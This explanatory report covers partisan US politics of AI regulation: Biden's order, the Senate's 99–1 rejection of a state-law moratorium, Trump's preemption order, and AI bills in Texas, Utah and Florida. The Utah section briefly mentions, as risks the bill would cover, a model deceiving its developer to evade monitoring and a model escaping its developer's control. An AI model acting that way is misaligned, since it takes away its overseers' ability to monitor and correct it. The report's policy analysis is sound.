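A survey of local officials conducted before Biden's order suggests that Republicans had not firmly opposed AI regulation all along, so his association with it could have affected their views. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two rounds of questions to elected officials in counties, cities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The nonprofit CivicPulse drew a random sample for each round and collected 524 complete responses in May and June 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds.

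The share of Republican officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68%, while the share of Democratic officials rose from 75% to 84%. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 percentage points to 16.

Different people answered the two rounds of the survey, so it can't show that individual Republicans changed their minds. The rise across all officials was statistically significant, but the difference between the two parties' rises was not, so Republicans may not have moved further than Democrats. Support for specific policies barely changed. In both years, Republicans supported most of them less than Democrats did, including rules to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair". That question combined safety with fairness, as Biden's order later did, so it is impossible to tell which of the two put Republicans off.

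Still, about two-thirds of Republican local officials agreed in principle that AI should be regulated five months before the order, so their party's opposition was not yet fixed, at least at that level of government. Members of Congress may have thought differently, and a township supervisor risks little by agreeing with a general statement. Hatz and colleagues also did not run a third round of the survey after October 2023, so their data can't show whether Republican support fell once Trump and his party had attacked the order.

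An Ipsos poll in the fall of 2023 found that over 70% of Republicans and of Democrats supported many of the order's measures, including standards and tests to make AI safe, according to Defense One. Republicans were less supportive of the measures on AI in criminal justice, and only 39% of them wanted to make it easier for highly skilled immigrants to come to the United States. Later polls have shown that most Republican voters still want AI regulated, so politicians seem to treat the issue as partisan much more than voters do.

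### The dispute over blame

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Defense One that by issuing such a large order on his own, Biden had "politicized this issue and derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action". In the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he called the Republican platform's promise to repeal the order a "backlash" against making AI law by decree. Thierer is skeptical of most AI regulation, so he probably had little objection to repeal. His claim about momentum is also only partly right. The Republican platform did oppose the order, but the House's bipartisan AI task force began its work after the order and still agreed on its recommendations.

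AI safety advocates disagree about how much they are to blame for Republican opposition to AI safety. Some think they made the mistake of working with whoever held power. They say that advocates took technical proposals to the Biden administration, which adopted a few, and that this was enough to turn Republicans against a cause most had never thought about. The mistake was easy to make, because anyone who believed that dangerous AI was a few years away, and that Congress would do nothing in that time, had good reason to prefer an order the president could sign alone.

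Advocates who take this view want the movement to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties, which rules out executive orders because they have no sponsors. They also think Biden's order wasn't worth bypassing Congress. They argue that it reduced the danger only slightly, because companies could still release whatever they liked, and that bypassing Congress made lawmakers less likely to pass the stronger law that was still needed. Defenders of the order answer that it drew attention to safety testing and made it respectable to talk about regulating how companies train models. They also expect a company to work harder on a dangerous flaw if it has to report the flaw to the government.

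Other advocates say Republicans would have resisted in any case, because they dislike regulation in general and wanted to reject everything Biden had done. Trump's list of 78 revocations fits this view. So does Cruz's opposition to an AI bill from John Thune, a fellow Republican, which Government Technology reported. If Republicans were rejecting Biden rather than safety testing, they might accept a similar proposal from someone else. One advocate who spoke with Republican congressional staff in 2025 found them willing to consider catastrophic risks but waiting to learn Trump's position.

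The two views are compatible, and some people hold both. General hostility to regulation explains Cruz's position well, but not why so many Republican local officials favored regulation in mid-2023 or why Trump singled out an order on AI at a rally in Iowa. Biden probably did not create the opposition, but he gave politicians who already disliked regulation an argument their voters would recognize.

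Endorsing only bipartisan bills might have avoided that, but it would not guarantee success. The Kids Online Safety Act and both federal privacy bills had sponsors from both parties, and none of them became law. A strict rule would also let either party decide which bills advocates may support.

### Whether one party is enough

Some advocates doubt that a party label is so harmful. Politicians can easily ignore a bipartisan idea because it offends nobody, while a party that adopts a cause brings it staff, money and attention. The party can pass laws when it is in power, and its supporters can work through agencies and charities when it is not, as environmentalists have done. Laws passed by one party can also last. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 without any Republican votes, and Republicans failed to repeal it in 2017 even though they held the presidency and both chambers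 of Congress.

Biden's order was not a law, so Trump could end it with a signature, whereas repealing the Affordable Care Act required votes that his party did not have. Trump can also veto any AI bill that Democrats pass alone until 2029, so until then a one-party strategy can produce little more than state laws. AI also changes much faster than health insurance, so Congress would have to keep updating any AI law, and a hostile party could weaken the law by refusing to help update it.

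### Safety advocates and ethics advocates

People who wanted AI regulated disagreed about its dangers. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, described a feud between "doomers", who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and "ethicists", who care about harms such as surveillance, discrimination and bad working conditions. Ethicists dismissed talk of extinction as hype, or as a trick by technology companies to distract people from what their products were already doing. Many doomers thought present harms were trivial compared with extinction.

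The feud was also political. The ethicists' concerns about race, labor and the environment were close to those of the contemporary left. Many doomers had more in common with libertarians in the technology industry or with national-security hawks, which gave them potential allies among Republicans. When Biden put both agendas into one order, Republicans attacked it with criticisms that applied to the ethicists' agenda, and the doomers lost their reporting requirement as well.

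The order's defenders gave different reasons for keeping it. In the same Defense One article, Kaushik said that Congress would need the information from developers to write good laws later. David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law warned that without the order, agencies would not know whether their algorithms were making decisions based on race or sex. Brian Chen of the research group Data & Society said that AI was "harming people now". A Republican senator might have been open to Kaushik's argument but would have heard the other two as well.

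Arnold and Toner thought the feud was helping technology lobbyists, who opposed both groups. They proposed policies that each side could support for its own reasons:

- more AI expertise in government
- better ways to measure what AI systems can do
- independent audits
- a public system for tracking AI incidents
- disclosure of companies' internal test results
- clear rules on who is liable when AI causes harm

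Most of these could also appeal to some Republicans, because an auditor or an incident database can serve people worried about bioweapons as well as people worried about biased hiring software. Liability is the exception, given Republican leaders' strong objections to new lawsuits in the privacy bills.

But a coalition of doomers and ethicists would still have to decide whether to ask for rules against discrimination. Republicans can call a bill with those rules woke, as they did with Biden's order, but without them the coalition may lose part of the left, just as the 2024 privacy bill lost the civil-rights groups.

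## The 99–1 Senate vote against a ban on state AI laws

After Trump revoked Biden's order, most new AI rules came from the states. In May 2025 House Republicans tried to ban state AI laws. The Senate rejected the ban 99–1 on July 1, although it had seemed likely to pass a day earlier.

### A ten-year ban in a budget bill

R Street analyst Adam Thierer proposed a pause on state AI laws in May 2024. A year later, the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's package of tax cuts and spending. It would have barred states from enforcing most laws that regulated AI, except those with criminal penalties. The House passed the bill 215–214 on May 22, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

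Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, announced 12 days after voting for the bill that she hadn't known the ban was in it. She said she would vote no if the Senate sent it back with the ban still in it. The bill had passed the House by one vote, so House leaders could not ignore her.

Republicans used a budget bill because Democrats could not filibuster it. But under the Senate's Byrd rule, everything in such a bill must concern the budget, so Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, the bill offered states $500 million in new broadband funds, and any state that took a share had to stop enforcing its AI laws. A state that broke that promise could also lose its part of an existing $42.5 billion broadband program. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules,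 accepted the condition, although Vice President JD Vance and others had expected her to reject it.

Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee called the new fund "optional" in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. That was true, but it made the ban a poor way to restrain the states Cruz most wanted to target. Obsolete reported that Montana and New York were due similar sums from the existing program, but that Montana's share equaled 22% of its state budget and New York's only 0.3%. New York could easily refuse the new money and keep its AI laws, while a rural Republican state would find it much harder. The link to broadband also gave opponents the simple warning that a state could lose its internet funding for protecting its citizens. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) concluded that the tactic had backfired.

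### The case for one national standard

Supporters of the moratorium had a legitimate aim. An AI company sells the same model in every state, and Obsolete argued that companies can cope with 50 sets of laws because they usually follow the strictest state's rules. But a Texas conservative could reasonably object that California legislators, whom no Texan elected, would then be setting the rules for Texas. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states partly to prevent this.

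State laws can also be expensive to follow even when they don't contradict each other. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that backed the moratorium, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation. A startup has to pay a lawyer to find out which of them cover its product. In the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, Thierer referred to more than 1,000 AI-related laws, though he was evidently counting bills too. The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation* reported that states had passed dozens of AI laws that year.

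Cruz added that Bill Clinton's light regulation of the internet in the 1990s had helped American firms overtake European ones. He also reused the arguments that had worked against Biden's order. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that Colorado's AI law would create "the left's DEI police", and that a Republican who voted to remove the moratorium would be giving "a massive gift to communist China".

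The moratorium's weakness was that it contained no national standard. Jay Obernolte, one of its main supporters in the House, had said in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing". OpenAI and Google had asked the administration for a federal framework along with preemption, although OpenAI wanted a voluntary one. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". Its supporters replied, correctly, that Congress could still write federal rules during the pause, but companies that had just won ten years without state laws would have had little reason to help.

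### The compromise and its collapse

In late June, Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul reportedly signed a letter asking John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, to remove the provision. If every Democrat opposed it, one more Republican would give the opponents a majority. Cruz therefore needed to win someone back. Blackburn was willing to bargain and had already offered to accept a two-year pause.

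On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year ban that would let states keep their laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name or likeness. Blackburn thought the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

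However, the deal protected those laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That night the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, published an analysis arguing that the text might not do what Blackburn wanted. In a statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, more than 130 advocacy groups explained that states had written many of these laws specifically to address AI and algorithms, so the laws burdened AI by design. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, warned that the deal threatened even the ELVIS Act, Tennessee's law against using AI to copy musicians' voices. Thierer, by contrast, expected states to disguise AI rules as general laws so that they would qualify for the exemptions.

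Nguyen recounts the next day, Monday, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. That morning, Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer with close ties to the White House, went on Steve Bannon's show *War Room* to attack what he called "AI amnesty". Bannon then called Blackburn and told her his audience would support her if she backed out. At 8 p.m. she called the provision "not acceptable", and an hour later she and Maria Cantwell filed an amendment to remove it entirely. Susan Collins of Maine joined them, becoming the fourth Republican opponent.

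Cruz's allies hoped that Trump would save the moratorium with a statement at 1 a.m., but he never made one. Cruz voted for Blackburn's amendment, which the Senate adopted at 4:24 a.m. according to the log of the Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025).

### Who changed Blackburn's mind

Bannon and Davis claimed credit for the victory, and Jason Van Beek, a lobbyist for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, agreed that events had gone much as they described. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. The legal analysis and Bannon's call reached her within about a day of each other, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The analysis may have given her a reason to leave the deal, and Bannon may have assured her that Trump's supporters would not punish her for it.

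The public pressure that Bannon's show produced was probably less important. Davis said that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times, which is about 170 calls and messages per senator even if they contacted only Republicans. His access to the president may have mattered more. AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* reports that Davis said he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, while David Sacks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Cruz pressed for Trump's support. Days earlier Cruz had predicted that few Republicans would be "eager to defy President Trump", but Trump stayed silent, so they could oppose the ban without defying him.

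Blackburn could not have held out so long without support from state Republicans. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors asked Congress to remove the provision, and 40 attorneys general from both parties opposed it. These officials were defending laws they had signed or had to enforce, so Cruz could hardly present the opposition as left-wing. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wrote to Cruz. She told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that the moratorium would undo a child-protection law her legislature had just passed, and that Texas could not respond for two years because its legislature had adjourned.

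Child-safety groups brought the most sympathetic witnesses, parents whose children had died after online harm. The parents told lawmakers that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. The music industry had influence through Blackburn, whose state includes Nashville. Her *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025) lists the state laws she had saved, starting with the ELVIS Act.

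AI safety groups did much of the organizing. According to Transformer, Blackburn probably would not have changed her mind without the work of Encode, ARI and the Institute for Law & AI. These groups often let others speak for the cause. For example, ARI held a press conference at which Republican state lawmakers argued against the ban (announced in MacKenzie 2025, *GOP State Leaders Urge Congress Not to Pass AI Law Moratorium*).

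### How close the vote really was

The 99–1 vote probably overstates how many senators wanted states to regulate AI. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, later explained the result by saying that people "want to be protected from abuse", but most Republican senators had been ready to accept the moratorium on Monday morning, and nothing about AI had changed by Tuesday.

Chilson gave a less flattering explanation, which the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (2025). He said that once Blackburn had left the deal, Republican leaders knew they might lose and arranged for everyone to vote the same way. In his account, they wanted to reunite the party before the vote on the whole bill, and to signal through a unanimous result that the tally didn't reflect senators' actual positions. Cruz had first suggested a voice vote, which would have recorded no names,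 but Blackburn asked for a roll call, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). The leaders had good reason to avoid a long fight, because the whole bill passed less than eight hours later by only 51–50, with Vance breaking the tie. One more Republican defection would have defeated it.

Chilson had supported the moratorium and so had reason to call the defeat narrow, but reports from its opponents also suggest that it was. Four Republicans, including Blackburn, had publicly joined her effort. Woolf also named Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as a rebel, and Obsolete reported concerns from Kevin Cramer of North Dakota and Rick Scott of Florida. If those reports missed nobody and senators had voted their real preferences, the moratorium would have lost by between 51–49 and 54–46.

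The only senator to vote no was Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement. He may have supported the ban, since he told The Dispatch that a "patchwork" of state laws would be a huge mistake. Mowshowitz thought Tillis was opposing every amendment on principle, but according to the press gallery's log, he had voted with the other Republicans a few hours earlier to let a colleague's amendment on teachers go ahead.

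The vote probably exaggerated Democratic agreement as well. Prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi had opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024, and some of them might have considered a different kind of preemption. A political consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that the companies had made Democratic support harder to win by putting the moratorium in Trump's signature bill, which no Democrat wanted to be seen helping.

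### The reasons Republicans gave

Some Republicans objected on principle to Washington overriding the states. Paul told Privacy Daily (*Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal*, 2025) that he was "not much on the federal government telling the states what to do", whatever the subject. Exemptions for children or musicians would not have resolved that objection, which would also apply to many federal safety laws.

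Blackburn also appealed to states' rights, but she was willing to let federal law override state law. She wrote that states should be free to act until Congress passed her own preemptive bills on children's safety, privacy and AI copies of people's voices and faces. She complained that Congress had done nothing yet. Later, at Trump's request, she wrote a bill to create a single federal rulebook for AI.

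Bannon and Davis were angrier at the companies themselves. Davis accused them of wanting to steal copyrighted work, harm children for profit and "cancel conservatives". Many Republicans had distrusted these companies since the disputes over social media posts about COVID-19 and elections. Thierer told the Associated Press that this hostility was "the differentiating factor". Republicans had used the charge of political bias to attack Biden's order, and it was now an argument for letting states regulate. Hawley shared the distrust but talked more about jobs. He asked The Dispatch whether America would still have accountants, lawyers and truck drivers.

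Hardly anyone mentioned catastrophe. Mowshowitz, who worries mostly about AI causing human extinction, noticed only the podcaster Joe Rogan mentioning it. Greene came close when she said she would not vote for "the development of skynet", the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, but her main complaint was about states' rights.

Transformer's editor thought the moratorium would have passed if it had covered only state laws against extreme risks. Nobody can test that, but Blackburn's conduct supports it. She accepted a five-year ban that she believed spared laws protecting children and artists, even though it had no exemption for laws about catastrophic risk. AI safety groups won because the moratorium also threatened many other people, and a narrower one would have left the groups with fewer allies.

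### The defense bill and Trump's order

Cruz told reporters in July that the moratorium would "absolutely" return. By November 17, House Republican leaders were considering preemption again, this time in the defense bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, from the Center for American Progress. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so leaders often try to attach measures that might fail alone. The Byrd rule does not apply to the defense bill, so supporters did not have to justify the ban as a budget measure. But Democrats can filibuster a defense bill, so Republicans could not pass this version alone.

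Much of the summer's opposition returned. The National Association of Attorneys General announced another joint letter to Congress in *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). UnHerd (2025) listed Bannon, Hawley, Paul and the governors Gavin Newsom, Ron DeSantis and Sanders among the opponents. But the industry had changed its message. Weigel reported in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025) that the nonprofit arm of an AI super PAC was running advertisements calling for federal standards to protect children and jobs. In early December, negotiators released the text of the defense bill without the ban.

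Trump then acted without Congress. In an order on December 11, 2025, he directed the attorney general to set up the task force that would sue states over their AI laws, and directed officials to list the laws it should challenge. States whose AI laws conflicted with the order could lose broadband funding, the same threat that had caused Cruz trouble in June. Mitchell reported that DeSantis and Hawley objected to the order's call for a federal law overriding state laws.

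An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot cancel a state law. A judge can strike down a state law that conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, but Congress had passed no frontier AI statute. The task force would have to find other arguments, such as that a state was unfairly burdening interstate commerce, and the state's law would stay in force until the task force won in court. The administration had more control over broadband grants, but Congress had created the program, and states could sue if they thought officials were adding conditions Congress had not allowed.

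The order could still have an effect even if the government won no court cases, because a legislator may not want to spend a year on a bill that the federal government has promised to attack. According to the consultant who spoke to Obsolete, companies had originally pushed for preemption to create this kind of doubt. But Trump still needed Congress to get the single national standard he wanted, so the order also asked his advisers to recommend a law.

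### Blocking a ban and passing a law

Opponents could defeat the moratorium without agreeing on how to regulate AI. Texas could keep its child-protection law and California its rules for AI companies without either state approving of the other's. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said it was "easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want". In the institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*, she said it was harder to decide what they did want.

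A federal law would have to settle questions that the moratorium's opponents could leave open. Paul would ask why Washington was involved at all. Blackburn would want protection for conservatives, and many Democrats would want rules against discrimination that Cruz would call woke. The senators would also have to decide whether states could pass stricter laws, a question that had already divided supporters of the privacy bills.

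Passing an AI safety law would also have required more Republican votes than defeating the moratorium did. Opposition from four Republican senators and President Trump's silence were enough to defeat the moratorium. A safety law in the same Senate would have needed 13 Republicans to end a filibuster, House leaders willing to schedule a vote, and Trump's signature. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who helps lead the Senate's AI caucus, saw little Republican interest in "any guardrails" even after the vote.

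Kak was still hopeful that shared anxieties about AI were creating new alliances. Paxton told the Associated Press that she wanted limited federal rules on national security and interstate commerce, with states free to handle harms to their own residents. That division is one possible basis for a law. It could suit many Republicans, and the federal part might well include tests of frontier models. But a company that accepted federal testing would probably want Congress to override state laws on the same models in return. AI safety groups would then have to defend those laws without much help from people whose main concerns were children and musicians.

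## AI bills in Republican-led states

Republican governors and attorneys general opposed the moratorium because it would have stopped their states from regulating AI, but Republican legislators struggled to pass AI regulation themselves. Republicans hold the governor's office and both legislative chambers in Texas, Utah and Florida, so Democrats could not have blocked a bill there. Texas passed an AI law in 2025, but only after its sponsor abandoned most of his first draft. In 2026, a frontier AI bill in Utah and a chatbot bill in Florida both failed after the White House objected to them.

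### The Texas law

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, filed the first draft of his AI bill in December 2024. It resembled a law that Colorado had adopted that year and covered "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that help decide things like who gets a job or a loan. Companies that built or used those systems would have had to assess them regularly and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Free-market groups attacked the draft as an import from Colorado and Europe.

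In March 2025 Capriglione introduced a much narrower bill, HB 149, which replaced most of the general duties with a list of forbidden uses. It bans building or deploying AI with the intent to encourage suicide or crime, produce sexual images of children, or discriminate illegally. Intent is hard to prove, and under the law unequal results alone do not prove it. State agencies must also tell residents when they are dealing with AI on a government website, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026). The law also bans collecting biometric identifiers without consent. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies first get 60 days to correct a violation. The House passed the bill 146–3, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025.

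Capriglione told Bloomberg Government that legislators could regulate "what AI could theoretically do" or ban the things they definitely did not want it to do, and that Texas had found bans more effective. Almost every rule for frontier AI is of the first kind, because it addresses something a model might do before the model does it.

### Utah's frontier AI bill

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, wanted to regulate what AI could theoretically do. His bill, HB 286, covered developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order. Most of its duties applied only to developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more.

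The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a late-January version of the bill, would have required those companies to publish and follow a "public safety plan" for catastrophic risks. The bill defined these as risks that a model would contribute to a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property. The model might do so by helping someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A company with a popular chatbot that minors were likely to use would also have needed a "child protection plan".

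Companies would have had to publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a model. They would have had 15 days to report a safety incident to the state's AI office, but only 24 hours to tell the police or another public safety agency if someone's life was in immediate danger. Reportable incidents included a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if that made a catastrophe more likely. Companies would also have had to report every three months on the risks of models they were using internally. The bill would have protected whistleblowers and let the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

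The Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) made the conservative case for the bill on the grounds that it created no new agency, did not dictate how companies should design their models, and gave trial lawyers no new right to sue. Republicans had disliked provisions of this kind in the federal privacy bills.

On the House floor, Fiefia argued for the bill by citing the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family says that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself. According to Utah Public Radio (2026), Fiefia said that the company had rushed the chatbot out to beat a competitor and had ignored its own safety protocols. The example suited the bill, which would have made it illegal for a company to ignore its published plan. But it did not address weapons or loss of control, which took up at least as much of the bill's text.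 The bill's announcement, published in Utah Policy as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, reported 90% support among Utah voters, a figure that warrants some caution because it came from the bill's supporters.

A Utah House committee approved HB 286 unanimously in late January. The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo dated February 12, calls HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo went to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate. Casey Snider, the House majority leader, then moved to "circle" the bill, or set it aside on the floor calendar. The session ended on March 6 without a vote.

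Fiefia blamed the White House memo for the failure of HB 286, according to Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). So did Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, who said in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) that the memo had created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom" the bill. But KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reported that the bill had been stuck since the beginning of February, before the memo arrived. The White House may have caused that delay too. *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, in the newsletter Model Republic, reported that officials had spent weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and had told him that no changes would help.

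The administration never explained publicly what was unfixable about the bill. Michael McKell, its Republican sponsor in the state Senate, said the White House had national security concerns, but he did not say what they were. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies objected to hearing this from David Sacks, who had pushed to loosen controls on selling Nvidia chips to China. "So they want it both ways," Toscano told NPR, according to KUER.

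Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, complained about the interference. He said it was "one thing if we're fighting China, and you're developing your model", but that selling "sexualized chatbots" to children in Utah was another. This argument supports only the child protection half of the bill, so Cox might sign those provisions into law and leave catastrophic risks to the federal government.

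### Florida's AI Bill of Rights

Ron DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights", which state senator Tom Leek sponsored as SB 482, would have required a parent's consent before a minor could open an account with a companion chatbot, which imitates a friend or partner. Chatbots would have had to remind users that they were talking to AI. The bill would also have restricted the sale of personal data, the use of a person's likeness without permission, and government contracts for foreign AI, but it had no rules for frontier AI. A company would have had 45 days to correct most violations before facing fines of $50,000, and a minor whom it recklessly allowed to open an account without consent could have received up to $10,000, according to WLRN's *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026).

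The bill was modest, but its supporters used strong language. Leek told the Senate that there was "an inherent evilness" in letting machines sustain a relationship that a user believes is real, and DeSantis warned of "an age of darkness and deceit". No Democrat quoted in the debates over Biden's order had talked about AI this way.

The Senate passed the bill 35–2 in early March, but Speaker Daniel Perez, a Miami Republican, never brought it up in the House. DeSantis then put it on the agenda of a special session. The Senate passed it again on April 28, 37–1 (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*). Perez again refused to take it up that day, saying that nobody had filed a House version.

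Perez said that AI regulation belonged to the federal government and that Trump did not want "50 different proposals". *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the White House contacted him and his staff in February to oppose the bill, but that a source close to the House leadership said he was already against it. Perez was also in a long feud with DeSantis, and the Miami Herald reported that he set aside the governor's vaccine bill in the same session, which suggests that the AI bill would have struggled even without White House opposition.

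Sam Garrison, who succeeded Perez as speaker of the Florida House in November, has since called on members to act urgently on AI after two years of deferring to Washington, according to *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026). Attorney General James Uthmeier wants much harsher rules than DeSantis did. He is investigating OpenAI because the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack. Uthmeier's proposal, described in *Florida Government Weekly Roundup* (2026), would make AI companies criminally liable when their products play a part in a crime and let courts suspend their business in the state. The legislature cannot consider it before March 2027 unless someone calls another special session.

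### Comparison with California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed by Democratic governors in late 2025, are the main state laws on frontier AI. The New York penalties in the table are the ones Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated before signing.

| Bill | Stated purpose | Main duties | Highest penalties | Words for the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 (died) | Guard against the most severe AI risks to children and the public | Publish safety and child protection plans, report incidents in 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million, then $3 million | "Catastrophic risk", "child safety risk" |
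| Florida SB 482 (died) | Protect children, vulnerable adults and consumers | Get parental consent for companion chatbots, remind users they are talking to a machine | $50,000 per violation | "Evilness", "darkness and deceit" |
| Texas HB 149 (law) | Encourage responsible AI and protect people from foreseeable risks | Avoid listed harmful uses, disclose government AI | $200,000 per violation, plus daily fines | Self-harm, crime, unlawful discrimination |
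| California SB 53 (law) | Make frontier developers open about catastrophic risks | Publish a safety framework, report incidents in 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | "Catastrophic risk" |
| New York RAISE Act (law) | Make frontier developers open about safety | Publish safety protocols, report incidents in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | "Critical harm" in the text legislators passed |

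Utah's bill was close to a copy of California's law, with the same computing and revenue thresholds, the same threshold of 50 deaths or injuries, and the same reporting deadline. Fiefia added the chapter on children and called the company's document a "public safety plan" instead of a "frontier AI framework". The White House may have refused to bargain because the two were so similar. Its officials were preparing to challenge California's law as onerous, which would have made it hard to accept nearly the same law in a Republican state.

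Bloomberg Government found that Republican legislators had mostly chosen narrow measures on deepfakes, biometric data or child safety, while Democratic states had generally gone further, with rules for high-risk systems and automated decisions. That is a fair description of the laws that passed, but Bloomberg Government counted Fiefia's bill among the narrow measures even though its rules for AI developers were as broad as California's. Some Republicans are willing to propose strong rules for frontier AI, at least when the rules come with protection for children.

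Democratic governors have also blocked or weakened AI safety bills. Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. New York's legislators approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul had them reduced.

### Calls from the White House

The clearest accounts of federal pressure come from two other states. In Tennessee, a bill by Republican state senator Ken Yager barred AI companies from misleading the public about major safety risks and required child safety plans. On April 7, he told the state Senate that "the White House called this morning about the bill". At the White House's suggestion, he offered an amendment that removed several provisions and focused the bill on child safety and reporting.

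In Missouri, Republican senator Joe Nicola wanted to make the owners and operators of AI systems responsible for the harm the systems caused. He told Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, that two Republican colleagues had held up his bill because they feared the state would lose almost $90 million in federal broadband money, the penalty threatened in Trump's December 2025 order. Nicola pointed out that Texas had passed an AI law and kept its money. He then called the White House, where Alex Meyer, the director of intergovernmental affairs, told him the bill was too broad and some of its penalties were "a bit steep". By April Nicola was writing an eleventh version.

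These calls suggest that the White House objected most to duties on developers and would tolerate narrower rules on children. Florida is an exception, because its bill was mainly about children and Trump's order had exempted child safety laws from its call for preemption. Advocates therefore cannot always rely on a child safety framing to protect a state bill from this administration.

The pressure also caused resentment. On March 3, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump to object, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They called state efforts "fully consistent with conservative principles". Thad Claggett of Ohio, who signed the letter, told Axios that he would ask the White House for its views on his bill, but only after he had finished writing it.

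### Ideology, lobbying and short sessions

White House pressure cannot explain why Texas narrowed its law, because Capriglione rewrote his bill nine months before Trump's order. His critics at the time were complaining about regulation in general, so ideology is the better explanation. It is a weaker explanation for Utah and Florida, where a unanimous committee and a nearly unanimous Senate supported new rules. It is also unclear which position was the conservative one. Carson Good, a DeSantis appointee, wondered why Florida Republicans trusted the federal government so much to protect their children.

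There is less direct evidence about lobbying. A super PAC opposed to most state AI laws endorsed Perez in April, but he had already refused to allow a vote in March, so the endorsement looks more like thanks than persuasion. Companies also lobbied hard in California and New York, which still passed laws. Lobbying may have weakened bills everywhere without causing much of the difference between the parties.

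Short sessions made it easier to stop a bill. Utah's legislature meets for 45 days a year, and the memo arrived with about three weeks left, which left little time to negotiate with an administration that has refused to say what it wants. California's legislature sits for most of the year and passed SB 53 a year after Newsom's veto. But Texas passed its law even though its legislature meets in regular session only every other year, and DeSantis used a special session to get more time in Florida and still lost.

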